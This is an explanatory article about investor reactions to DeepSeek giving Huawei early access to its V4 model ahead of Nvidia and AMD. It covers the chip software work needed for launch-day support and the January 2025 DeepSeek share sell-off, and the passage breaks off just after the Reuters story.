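# How investors reacted when DeepSeek gave its V4 model to Huawei before Nvidia and AMD

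## What did DeepSeek withhold from Nvidia and AMD?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that lets anyone download its models. In early 2026 it was preparing a new flagship model, V4. On 25 February, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) that the company had given V4 to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers before its launch, but not to Nvidia or AMD, the leading American makers of AI chips. Investors paid attention because an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a steep fall in AI-related shares in January 2025.

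Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with the fund's backing. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that companies use to train and run most leading AI models. AMD sells a rival line, the Instinct MI series. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company in Shenzhen, makes the Ascend chips. CP24's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* quotes He Hui of the consultancy Omdia, who described them as China's "best homegrown alternative to Nvidia". Since 2022, American export controls have limited which AI chips Chinese firms may buy, giving them a practical reason to want Ascend to work.

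All of these products are AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations of AI models. They are used for training, which makes a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Early access mostly concerns inference, which companies measure and price in tokens, the small units of text that a model takes in and puts out.

V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek (2026) published it in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

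A layer of software sits between a model and a chip. Nvidia's is CUDA, Huawei's is CANN and AMD's is ROCm. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips in scientific computing, compares CANN to the CUDA Toolkit and lists its parts: a compiler, tools that start jobs on the chip and manage its memory, libraries of fast routines, and a library for passing data between chips. Software written for one layer is not easily moved to another. On Ascend, the popular open-source inference program vLLM runs through a separate plugin that rewrites large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the plugin only partly matches the CUDA version's features, and that how closely it matches them varies by release.

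### What a chipmaker does with an unreleased model

A new model usually runs on a chip some time before it runs well. Engineers first load it into an inference program and check that its answers are right. Even at this stage, errors can go unnoticed. V4-Pro passes data between its layers in blocks of 7,168 numbers, but one routine in Nvidia's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, had a fixed width of 4,096. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers got an error message as a result and removed the check that produced it. For more than a week afterwards, the program returned corrupted text when it ran V4-Pro on its default settings.

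Next the engineers time each operation and look for the slow ones. One slow operation in V4 selects the parts of a long text that matter for the next word. With a million tokens of text, it has to choose among about 256,000 candidates. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), by the developers of the open-source inference program SGLang, reports that a simple version took more than 100 microseconds, longer than the calculations before or after it. The developers wrote a replacement that avoids sorting the whole list and takes about 15 microseconds. Programmers call such a routine a kernel. If nobody has written a fast kernel for an operation, the software uses a general-purpose one, and a model that relies on many of these can be too slow to use.

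Software for V4 also has to handle its number format and memory use. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters in a four-bit format called FP4, and a chip whose software handles only eight-bit numbers has to move about twice as much data for the same answer. The model also stores intermediate results while it answers. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro's store at a million tokens is a tenth the size of the one the company's previous model needed. The smaller store requires more complex software, because V4 splits it into several differently compressed parts, and LMSYS had to write new bookkeeping code to keep five pools of memory synchronized.

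On launch day, the chipmaker or the open-source developers it works with publish the code, settings and often speed measurements. The industry calls this "Day 0" support.

Huawei has more of this work to do than Nvidia. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), a paper from Huawei, points out that each new model family brings operations that engineers must rearrange for Ascend. Engineers also have few public Ascend kernels to learn from, a problem *AscendOptimizer* (2026) tries to ease with an automated tuning program. The program produced faster versions of just over half of the 101 real Ascend routines it was tested on, which suggests that much of the current code could run faster.

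### What Reuters reported, and what the headlines added

Reuters based its story on two unnamed people "familiar with the matter", who said DeepSeek had not shown V4 to American chipmakers for performance tuning. They said it had given early access to domestic suppliers, including Huawei, which gave those suppliers a head start of several weeks. Reuters described this as a break with standard practice, since AI developers typically share major models with Nvidia and AMD before release, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff. Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek did this. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

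DeepSeek withheld an advance copy of V4 for a matter of weeks. The story mentions no cancelled chip orders and no restrictions on using V4 after its release. It also quotes an analyst, Ben Bajarin, who thought the effect on Nvidia and AMD was minimal.

Headline writers used stronger verbs. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology paper, ran Li's *DeepSeek shuts out Nvidia, AMD in V4 move tied to US chip tensions*. Outlook Business put the headline *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch, Picks China Amid US Chip Row* over a text that relayed Reuters, and The Daily Perspective ran *DeepSeek Locks Out Nvidia and AMD, Handing Huawei a Software Edge* (2026). *DeepSeek Favors Domestic Chips for V4 Launch, Sidelining U.S. Giants* changed early access to "exclusive early access". Reuters had not used the word "exclusive", and its sources did not address whether anyone besides chipmakers, such as the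 developers of inference software, also had the model.

V4's licence lets anybody run it on any chip, so it is wrong to say that DeepSeek "banned" the American companies. "Bypassed" is also misleading, because it suggests that DeepSeek managed without Nvidia's hardware. The same Reuters story carried a US official's allegation that the company had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Some coverage was more careful. PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access...* kept both "reportedly" and "early access". The AI newsletter The Batch used the headline *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, but wrote that DeepSeek had "not yet" given the American firms a chance to test V4, and that the step might be "more symbolic than significant".

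### From Lunar New Year to 24 April

V4 arrived more than two months later than the press had first expected.

- **9 January 2026.** The Information (2026), a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek would launch its next flagship in the coming weeks. CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) gave the date as mid-February, which would have put it around the Lunar New Year holiday. Reuters could not verify the report.
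- **25 February.** The holiday had passed without a launch when Reuters published its story about early access. Around the same time The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* expected V4 the following week.
- **3 April.** The Information reported that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips and would probably appear within weeks.
- **24 April.** DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash as a preview, with the parameters free to download. The final versions followed on 31 July and 13 August.

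Eight weeks passed between the February story and the launch, so Huawei's head start may have been longer than the sources described. DeepSeek could also have given Nvidia or AMD access to V4 during that time.

### What the head start was worth

Within hours of V4's release, Huawei said its whole line of large Ascend systems could run the model and credited close work with DeepSeek beforehand, as Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Huawei also published a tuning guide and speed figures. Shan and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, examined a recording of V4 running on the new Ascend 950DT and found real optimization. For example, Huawei had moved the planning of V4's attention step onto a small processor on the chip itself, which avoids a trip back to the host computer. By their count,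 Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA were the only software layers that properly supported V4 on launch day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 over a year earlier, they had counted only CUDA.

Other Chinese chipmakers claimed the same success. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) listed seven besides Huawei, some of them for V4-Flash only, and noted that chips other than Nvidia's had typically lagged by months. Those claims are hard to reconcile with a count of two, but the companies probably meant that the model ran, while Shan and colleagues were asking whether it ran well. Good software also could not make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek warned that its capacity to serve V4 would stay limited until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950PR systems in volume in the second half of the year.

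Shan and colleagues found that vLLM and SGLang also ran V4-Pro on Nvidia's chips from the moment of release, mostly without trouble, and Nvidia published its own instructions and early speed figures. Much of the preparation for Nvidia's hardware could go ahead even if Nvidia itself was left out, because DeepSeek's engineers write CUDA code themselves. Their technical report describes a kernel that overlaps calculation with the passing of data between chips, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. They tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and the version they published is for CUDA. The SGLang developers very likely had help before the launch too, since LMSYS thanked DeepSeek for "the Day-0 collaboration".

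AMD fared worse. On launch day its MI355X chip produced one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read, and its software could not yet use the four-bit version of the model. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* tracked the recovery:

| Date | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 May | 167 | 10.1 |
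| 21 May | 2,256 | 9.4 |

SemiAnalysis called this a 110-fold gain. That figure overstates AMD's progress a little, because the chip could already reach 67 tokens per second on the first day if each user received less than one token per second. From that starting point, the gain is about 33-fold. Either way, the model was usable on AMD's chip about a week after release. In June, AMD (2026) wrote that "Day 0 is one day," a view it has an obvious interest in promoting.

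There is only weak evidence that AMD did badly in those weeks because it had no early copy. Shan and colleagues attribute the bad start to AMD's immature software. AMD had advertised "close collaboration with the DeepSeek team" and launch-day support for V3, but they say its software did not work properly on launch day then either. A few weeks with an advance copy of V4 would not have closed the gap with Nvidia. Even in late May, after AMD's rapid gains, Nvidia's B200 chip still delivered roughly five times as much as AMD's MI355X at the speeds users normally want, although the two chips have similar specifications.

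An advance copy also loses its value quickly when the model is open-weight. The developer of a closed model decides which chips will run it, but once DeepSeek had published V4's parameters, any chipmaker could work on running the model on its own chips. Nvidia converted V4-Flash to its four-bit format, NVFP4, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* page offers that version alongside DeepSeek's. By June, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, Nvidia's GB300 systems were producing about 11,200 tokens per second per chip, up from 2,200 at launch, at the same speed for each user. Part of that fivefold gain came from switching on a technique that drafts several tokens ahead, which the April measurement had left out. The rest came from improvements that Nvidia and the SGLang developers made to kernels, settings and memory management after the release.

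## What happened to share prices in the January 2025 DeepSeek shock?

DeepSeek had already moved share prices once, thirteen months before the Reuters story about V4. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Over the weekend, investors had begun to think AI models might need far fewer chips than previously assumed.

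### Two models and an app

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, the company said it had built V3 in two months for less than $6 million, using Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a scaled-down version of a leading Nvidia chip, made to comply with American export controls.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out the steps of a solution before it answers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts it broadly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific problems. But DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable chips could offer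 it, and competition would keep its price near the cost of renting those chips.

Investors hardly reacted in the first few days. Nvidia closed at $140.83 on 21 January, the first trading day after the release, and at $147.22 two days later, according to StatMuse. Other news that week encouraged buyers of AI shares. President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and on Friday 24 January Meta said it would raise its capital spending on AI by about half, to as much as $65 billion. Nvidia fell 3% that Friday, to $142.62.

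DeepSeek's phone app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, according to Zhao (2025) in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*. The same day, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race.

Very little of the cost information was new. R1's price had been public for a week and V3's training cost for about a month. Taboga describes the reaction as delayed, with share prices moving only after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. Zhao's Google search data fit that account. American searches for "DeepSeek" jumped on the day of R1's release, kept climbing, and peaked on 28 January.

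### The falls on 27 January

Asian markets opened first. *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025) reported that Nvidia was already down more than 5% on an overnight trading system, and that Advantest, a Japanese Nvidia supplier, had fallen as much as 8.6% in Tokyo. Some Chinese AI-related shares rose by the most their exchange allows in a day.

In New York, Nvidia opened at $124.80, so almost three quarters of the day's fall had happened before regular trading began. Investors then traded about 819 million Nvidia shares, three and a half times as many as on Friday.

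Most of the closing figures below come from Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The figures for Micron, AMD and Amazon come from Techzine's *Tech stocks sink due to DeepSeek, but a rebound is in sight*, and those for Apple and Meta come from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025). The S&P 500 figure comes from Taboga.

| Company or index | Change on 27 January 2025 | Main link to AI |
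|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | −29.9% | Equipment for data centres |
| Vistra | −28.3% | Electricity |
| Marvell | −19.1% | Data-centre chips |
| Broadcom | −17.4% | Data-centre chips |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | AI accelerators |
| Oracle | −13.8% | Cloud data centres |
| Micron | −11.7% | Memory for AI accelerators |
| AMD | −6.4% | AI accelerators, alongside other processors |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Buys and designs chips, sells AI models |
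| Microsoft | −2.1% | Buys chips, backs OpenAI |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Buys chips, sells cloud computing |
| Meta | +1.9% | Buys chips |
| Apple | +3.3% | Spends less on AI than its peers |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.2% | Chip companies |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | Mostly technology companies |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Large US companies |

Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday and $118.42 on Monday, a fall of $24.20. In another version of their story, Carew, Cooper and Banerjee put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, which implies about 24.49 billion shares. On that count, the company's value fell from $3.49 trillion to $2.90 trillion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* gives a slightly lower figure, probably because of a different closing price. NBC DFW gives Monday's close as $118.58, and the 16-cent difference across 24.49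 billion shares comes to $3.9 billion, about the size of the gap.

Either figure was more than double the previous record, Nvidia's own one-day loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Chip, power and infrastructure companies linked to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). The Philadelphia index had its worst day since March 2020. It had a worse one on 5 June 2026, when it fell 10.3% after a weak report from Broadcom, according to Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026).

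That evening, Trump told a dinner for House Republicans in Miami that the release of DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", according to the transcript on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The New York market had already closed, so his remarks cannot have caused the sell-off. News reports often led with the "wake-up call" phrase, but most of what he said about DeepSeek was favourable. He called a cheaper method "a positive" because American companies would be able to copy it and spend less for the same result. He also said that nobody really knew whether the reports were true. As heise online's *DeepSeek hype* observed, the lower spending that Trump welcomed probably worried investors most.

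### Why investors sold

The investors who sold feared that DeepSeek's low costs could hurt Nvidia's sales. DeepSeek appeared to have matched the best American models with much less computing. If other companies could do the same, they would need fewer chips for each model and might cut the large orders they had planned. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for new power plants and large data centres. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée pointed out that the whole supply chain depended on heavy spending by a few hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. If even two or three of them had changed their plans, every supplier would have been affected.

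Nvidia's high valuation made its shares sensitive to any such doubt. They had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Before the sell-off, they traded at 33 times the profit analysts expected for the coming year, according to Vishnoi and Hsu. If those forecasts stayed the same, Monday's fall lowered the multiple to about 27.

A simple valuation formula shows how little had to change for that to happen. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit grows at a steady rate for ever, the price divided by next year's profit equals 1/(r − g), where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth rate. A multiple of 33 means that r − g is about 3.0%, and a multiple of 27 means that it is about 3.7%. If investors lowered their estimate of long-run growth by about 0.7 percentage points, the price would fall by as much as it did that Monday. The formula is much too simple to value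 Nvidia, whose growth was neither steady nor likely to last for ever. But it shows how the company could lose $593 billion in market value even if no customer cancelled an order.

The pattern of gains and losses fits the sellers' reasoning well. Shares in companies that supply data centres with chips, equipment or electricity fell furthest. Shares in companies that buy the chips did better, and Meta's rose even though it had promised one trading day earlier to spend up to $65 billion. Cheaper AI would cut Meta's costs, and Meta does not depend on selling access to its models. Investors may also have feared that DeepSeek would take customers from American AI companies, which would help explain the falls in Alphabet and Microsoft. Share prices could reflect little of that fear because OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed.

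AMD lost 6.4%, much less than Nvidia, although both companies sell AI accelerators. AMD earned a larger share of its money than Nvidia did from ordinary processors for PCs and servers, and its shares had risen much less over the previous two years, so its share price depended less on expected AI growth.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost of training V3 alarmed investors more than any other number. DeepSeek put it at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Taboga notes that this figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a model to see the effect. Because the figure was a notional rent for the final training run, it also excluded salaries and the cost of buying chips and building a data centre.

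Many people attached the $5.576 million figure to R1, but it was for V3. *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* (McKenna, 2025), for example, reported the claim that DeepSeek had built R1 for $6 million. A later peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of R1's additional stage of training at about $294,000. The two add up to $5.87 million, so the mix-up made little difference to the total, but neither figure includes the research that led to the models.

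Even for a single training run, $5.6 million was low. Taboga compares it with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of the computing costs of training three other models: $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These comparisons are fairer than those with the totals in the headlines, because all four figures cover only the computing for training. Some of the gap came from timing, since GPT-4 was almost two years old when V3 appeared. Some of the rest came from design, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion and so needs far less calculation per token. DeepSeek's engineers did save money, but only on the training run, which was one part of the work.

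Investors often compared DeepSeek's training cost figure with the capital spending of American technology companies, which is a different kind of expense. Meta's $65 billion was meant to pay for buildings and chips that would last for years and be used for many training runs, failed experiments, and inference. DeepSeek's figure covered only one successful training run. Even a very large fall in the cost of that run is weak evidence of how many chips a company with hundreds of millions of users will need.

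Some analysts also doubted the figure. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush thought DeepSeek's claims were at the very least deeply misleading, according to McKenna. Heise online cited speculation, already weeks old, that DeepSeek had access to more Nvidia chips than it admitted. Taboga writes that the company had reported most of its savings itself and that later analyses raised doubts about them. Nvidia's statement that day praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement" and indicated that DeepSeek had not broken the export controls.

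The doubts about DeepSeek's honesty mattered less than what its figure covered. Even if the figure was accurate, it was never an estimate of the cost of running an AI company.

### Cheaper computing can mean more computing

The best-known argument against the sell-off was that chipmakers would not suffer even though DeepSeek had made AI much cheaper. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox that Monday. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many more uses for cheaper steam power. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong," arguing that large falls in the cost of computing had repeatedly expanded the market for it.

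Whether the argument holds depends on how much use rises when the price falls. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by 90%, people have to run more than ten times as many tasks before total demand for computing grows. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Total demand grows only if the elasticity is above one. Nadella and Gelsinger were in effect betting that it was, against the investors who sold.

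Analysts at the investment bank Cantor agreed with Nadella and Gelsinger. They wrote that fears of a peak in GPU spending were "farthest from the truth", expected the industry's demand for computing to grow, and recommended buying Nvidia shares.

Morningstar, an investment research company, had a different reason for keeping its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. Its strategist Brian Colello believed that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. When chips are scarce, a more efficient model lets customers do more with the chips they get, but they still buy all they can. This argument doesn't depend on an assumption about elasticity, but it holds only while the shortage lasts. Colello also saw a risk that the big cloud companies would pause their plans. Nvidia's shares were about 10% above Morningstar's estimate on Friday and about 9% below it by Monday evening.

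Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, made a weaker argument. He called the sell-off an over-reaction because DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centres. He confused the app with the model. The app runs on a phone but sends each request to a data centre, and the model, with 671 billion parameters, is far too large for a phone or an ordinary PC. Angelo Zino of the research firm CFRA told McKenna that the direction of the moves made sense but their size perhaps did not.

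Contrary to the sellers' expectations, Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion, Taboga reports. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice.

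That may give cheaper models too much credit. Over the same period, companies moved to reasoning models and to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. Both use many more tokens per task. OpenRouter also serves only part of the market, and some of its growth came from developers who had previously bought access elsewhere. The figures show that demand for chips did not fall as the sellers had feared, but not how much of the growth would have happened if DeepSeek had never published R1.

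### What event studies found

A share can fall because the whole market is falling, so economists estimate how much the share usually moves with the market and subtract that from its actual change on the day. The result is called the abnormal return. For Nvidia the correction is small. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, so even if Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the index, the market would account for 3 of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost. Even that overstates the market's effect, because Nvidia's own fall pulled the index down.

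Zhao, then a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, applied a fuller version of this method to US companies in an early draft from July 2025. The draft uses the Fama-French three-factor model, which predicts a share's return from the market's return, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference in returns between companies whose shares are cheap and expensive relative to their book value. Zhao added up each company's abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. The total averaged -4.6% for providers of generative AI and their hardware suppliers.

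That is much smaller than Nvidia's 17% fall, partly because it is an average over many companies and partly because the longer window includes the Stargate rally before the sell-off and the partial rebound the day after it. Nvidia itself was only 8.4% lower on 28 January than at its close on 21 January.

Zhao focused mainly on companies that might use AI, and counted how often their executives mentioned generative AI on investor calls in 2023 and 2024. At least half of the companies had no mentions, so any company with any mention counted as highly exposed. These companies gained 1.2% relative to the others, which Zhao converts into about $200 billion for 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. The gain lasted at least a month. It was larger among companies short of money and among those with secrets to protect, as one would expect if they valued a free model they could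 run on their own computers.

Other news could have affected these results. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, and in the same Miami speech he promised tariffs on foreign-made chips. Investors could first act on that promise on the last day of Zhao's window. Zhao checked for this by sorting companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs, rather than AI, and found no significant effect. That is reassuring about the companies that use AI, but less so about the chipmakers, because they were the obvious target of the tariffs.

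*Silicon Disruption* (2025), an event study from New York University, also finds a significantly negative reaction among US semiconductor shares. Taboga presents simple price changes without trying to isolate DeepSeek's effect, and warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time. The argument that DeepSeek was the main cause of Monday's fall therefore depends less on statistics than on the pattern of losses across companies and the absence of other news large enough to explain the drop.

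### How long Nvidia's shares took to recover

Nvidia rose 8.9% to $128.99 on Tuesday 28 January, recovering a little under half of Monday's loss. But the shares closed at $116.66 on 3 February, below their level on the day of the sell-off.

Nvidia's shares came close to a full recovery in February. Convextrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2025* lists a high of $140.11 that month, about 2% below the $142.62 close before the shock. The shares then fell much further, reaching $94.31 on 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. That low was a third below the price before the DeepSeek sell-off. The shares recovered during May, passed $142.62 in June, about five months after the shock, and ended the year at $186.50.

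Investors probably worried about DeepSeek for less than the five months the shares took to recover fully. The shares had made up most of the loss within four weeks, and the tariffs contributed a lot to the delay after that. An investor who bought at Monday's close and held until the end of 2025 would have gained 57%, but would have been down by a fifth in early April.

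## What did financial commentators say about V4 in February and March 2026?

In *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, Reinicke called the DeepSeek sell-off a knee-jerk reaction, but also a reminder of how quickly innovation can change the market's course. V4 soon gave commentators a reason to ask whether another sell-off could follow. Until 25 February 2026, they wrote about V4 as a cheap, capable model that DeepSeek was about to release. After the Reuters story, they turned to which chipmakers had received it early, which has different consequences for share prices.

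### Three different fears

Warnings about V4 drew on three fears, and each of them threatens different companies.

The narrowest argument concerns chip sales in China. If V4 runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, Chinese companies that want to offer it have less reason to buy American ones. Nvidia and AMD could lose only what they sell in China, or what they hoped to sell there if Washington relaxed its export controls.

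Nvidia also faces a slower risk of losing its software advantage. Most AI developers write for its CUDA software, so they tend to keep buying its chips. If leading developers start preparing their models for Huawei's CANN first, that advantage could weaken, perhaps even outside China, though this would take many models and probably years. Huawei's early access to V4 would be a small sign of that shift.

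The fear about prices is older than the Reuters story. A good, cheap V4 that anyone could host might force OpenAI, Anthropic and other Western companies to charge less. Their margins would shrink, and they and the hyperscalers might then order fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia indirectly. This fear doesn't depend on Huawei, because a cheap V4 tuned entirely for Nvidia's chips would put the same pressure on prices.

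The fears also partly conflict. Hosting companies in America and Europe mostly use Nvidia's chips, so if V4 ran badly on them, it would be expensive to offer there and would have little effect on Western prices. DeepSeek could still sell cheap access from its own Huawei machines, but only if it had enough of them, and in April it warned that it did not.

### Before the Reuters story

The first forecast, and one of the calmest, came on 10 February from the Japanese bank Nomura, which expected V4 within days. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, summarized it the next day in *Is a new DeepSeek model coming?* (2026). Nomura did not think V4 would bring back the previous year's panic about demand for computing. It saw no end to capital spending by the big cloud companies, which were still racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities).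 Another cheap model would also be less of a surprise, because the market already had several. DeepSeek's models had once accounted for more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on open-source models, but rivals had taken much of that share by the second half of 2025.

Nomura expected two new techniques to make V4 cheaper to train and run. One, which DeepSeek calls mHC, limits how signals change as they pass between a model's layers. This stops them from growing out of control or dying away, so training a very deep model is less likely to fail. The other, Engram, moves fixed knowledge such as names and set expressions into a lookup table. The table can sit in ordinary computer memory, which frees more of an accelerator's scarce and expensive high-bandwidth memory for calculation. Chinese companies had trouble getting powerful chips and high-bandwidth memory, so Nomura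 regarded the techniques as a way to adapt to Chinese hardware.

Nomura made the same argument that Satya Nadella had made in January 2025, that cheaper AI would lead to more use. It pointed to agents such as Alibaba's Qwen app, which had begun to carry out multi-step tasks and so called on a model more often. More use would lead to more data centres being built, which would benefit Chinese hardware makers. Nomura also expected V4 to reduce AI companies' heavy capital spending. But lower spending by AI companies reduces chipmakers' revenue unless use grows enough to make up for it.

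Nomura was optimistic about worldwide spending, but it also expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, so an Nvidia shareholder who agreed with the bank could still worry about China.

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages features in *The Big Short*, disagreed with the bank about data centres. According to Wallstreetcn's *"The Big Short" predicts another "DeepSeek Impact"* (2026), published on 17 February, he had reposted an analysis of DeepSeek's coming model and thought its low-cost design would hurt the boom in American data-centre investments. Kotova, writing for the investment site Oninvest, reported a chat in which Burry called V4 a new threat to a trillion-dollar data-centre project that depended on expensive Nvidia chips that used a lot of power.

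Burry had bet against Nvidia in 2025, and in the same chat he also wrote about his own holdings in Chinese companies. He had repeatedly argued that Nvidia and its customers were inflating a bubble, and V4 gave him a new example. It would support his argument only if American companies cut their orders because of V4, which they had not done after R1.

The warnings intensified around 23 February, when CNBC reported that V4 would probably launch soon, judging by the timing of DeepSeek's earlier releases. Wilkins cited this report in *American AI Industry Trembles as Deepseek Prepares to Release New Model*, an article for the technology site Futurism, and wrote that "things could get ugly" for the Nasdaq if V4 could compete with the current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025 and planned to spend another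 $650 billion or so in 2026, so investors had more to lose than a year earlier.

The Motley Fool, a publisher of share tips whose articles also appear on Nasdaq.com, drew the opposite lesson from much the same spending. The Motley Fool's *Better Artificial Intelligence Stock* (2026), published on 15 February, put five companies' planned AI spending at $700 billion and cited a forecast by the fund manager Cathie Wood that spending on data centres would reach $1.4 trillion in 2030. It then discussed whether Nvidia or AMD was the better share to own. Chipmakers could lose a lot if customers with budgets of that size changed their minds, but in February those customers were planning to buy more.

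Wilkins made two mistakes about January 2025. The first was to compare the cost of V3's final training run with the hyperscalers' budgets, as many investors had done at the time. Wilkins also wrote that the Nasdaq fell when V3 "made its debut", although V3 had been out for a month by then. Wallstreetcn's summary of Nomura's forecast also attributes the fall to V3, so alarmed commentators were not the only ones to make this second mistake. It suggests that investors judge a DeepSeek model on the day it appears, which they did not do in 2025.

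On 23 February the news site Catenaa went further than Wilkins. Its article *DeepSeek V4: Bad News for Nasdaq Stocks* (2026) described the fear that huge spending on AI would be hard to justify if DeepSeek could match American models cheaply. It cited reports that V4 beat ChatGPT and Claude, especially on long coding prompts. Wallstreetcn attributed a similar claim to internal tests, which outsiders could not check. After the April release, BusinessWorld reported that benchmark data from Artificial Analysis placed V4-Pro among the leading open-weight models, without a clear lead over the others.

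Catenaa was also unusual in giving market figures. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell more than 700 points that Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.1%. Catenaa called the session "a preview" of what V4 might do. But it also listed President Trump's changing tariff plans, geopolitical tension and Nvidia's coming results as worries for investors, and gave no evidence that DeepSeek had caused any of the fall. With so much other news that day, the fall is poor evidence about V4, which only a small circle of people had used.

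Catenaa's article predicted a market reaction with certainty: "The key question isn't whether markets will react. They will." It then reassured readers that such falls do not last and that the previous one had been a chance to buy. It based this on one example, even though it reported that the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that tracks chip shares, had still not recovered a month after the shock. The article also applied the Jevons paradox to business customers who might adopt AI once it cost less.

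The cryptocurrency exchange BingX published a short item, *DeepSeek V4 Launch on February 23, 2026 Puts Fresh Pressure on Nasdaq* (2026), with much the same arguments for and against. The headline gave a launch date, but the text said only that DeepSeek was preparing to release V4. DeepSeek released it two months later.

Neither Wilkins nor Catenaa mentioned Huawei. Their warnings would have read the same if DeepSeek had sent Nvidia the first copy.

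### After the Reuters story

Reuters published its report on the day Nvidia was due to announce its quarterly results. Technology shares had been selling off for weeks, and investors wanted reassurance that so much spending on AI still made sense, as Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that morning.

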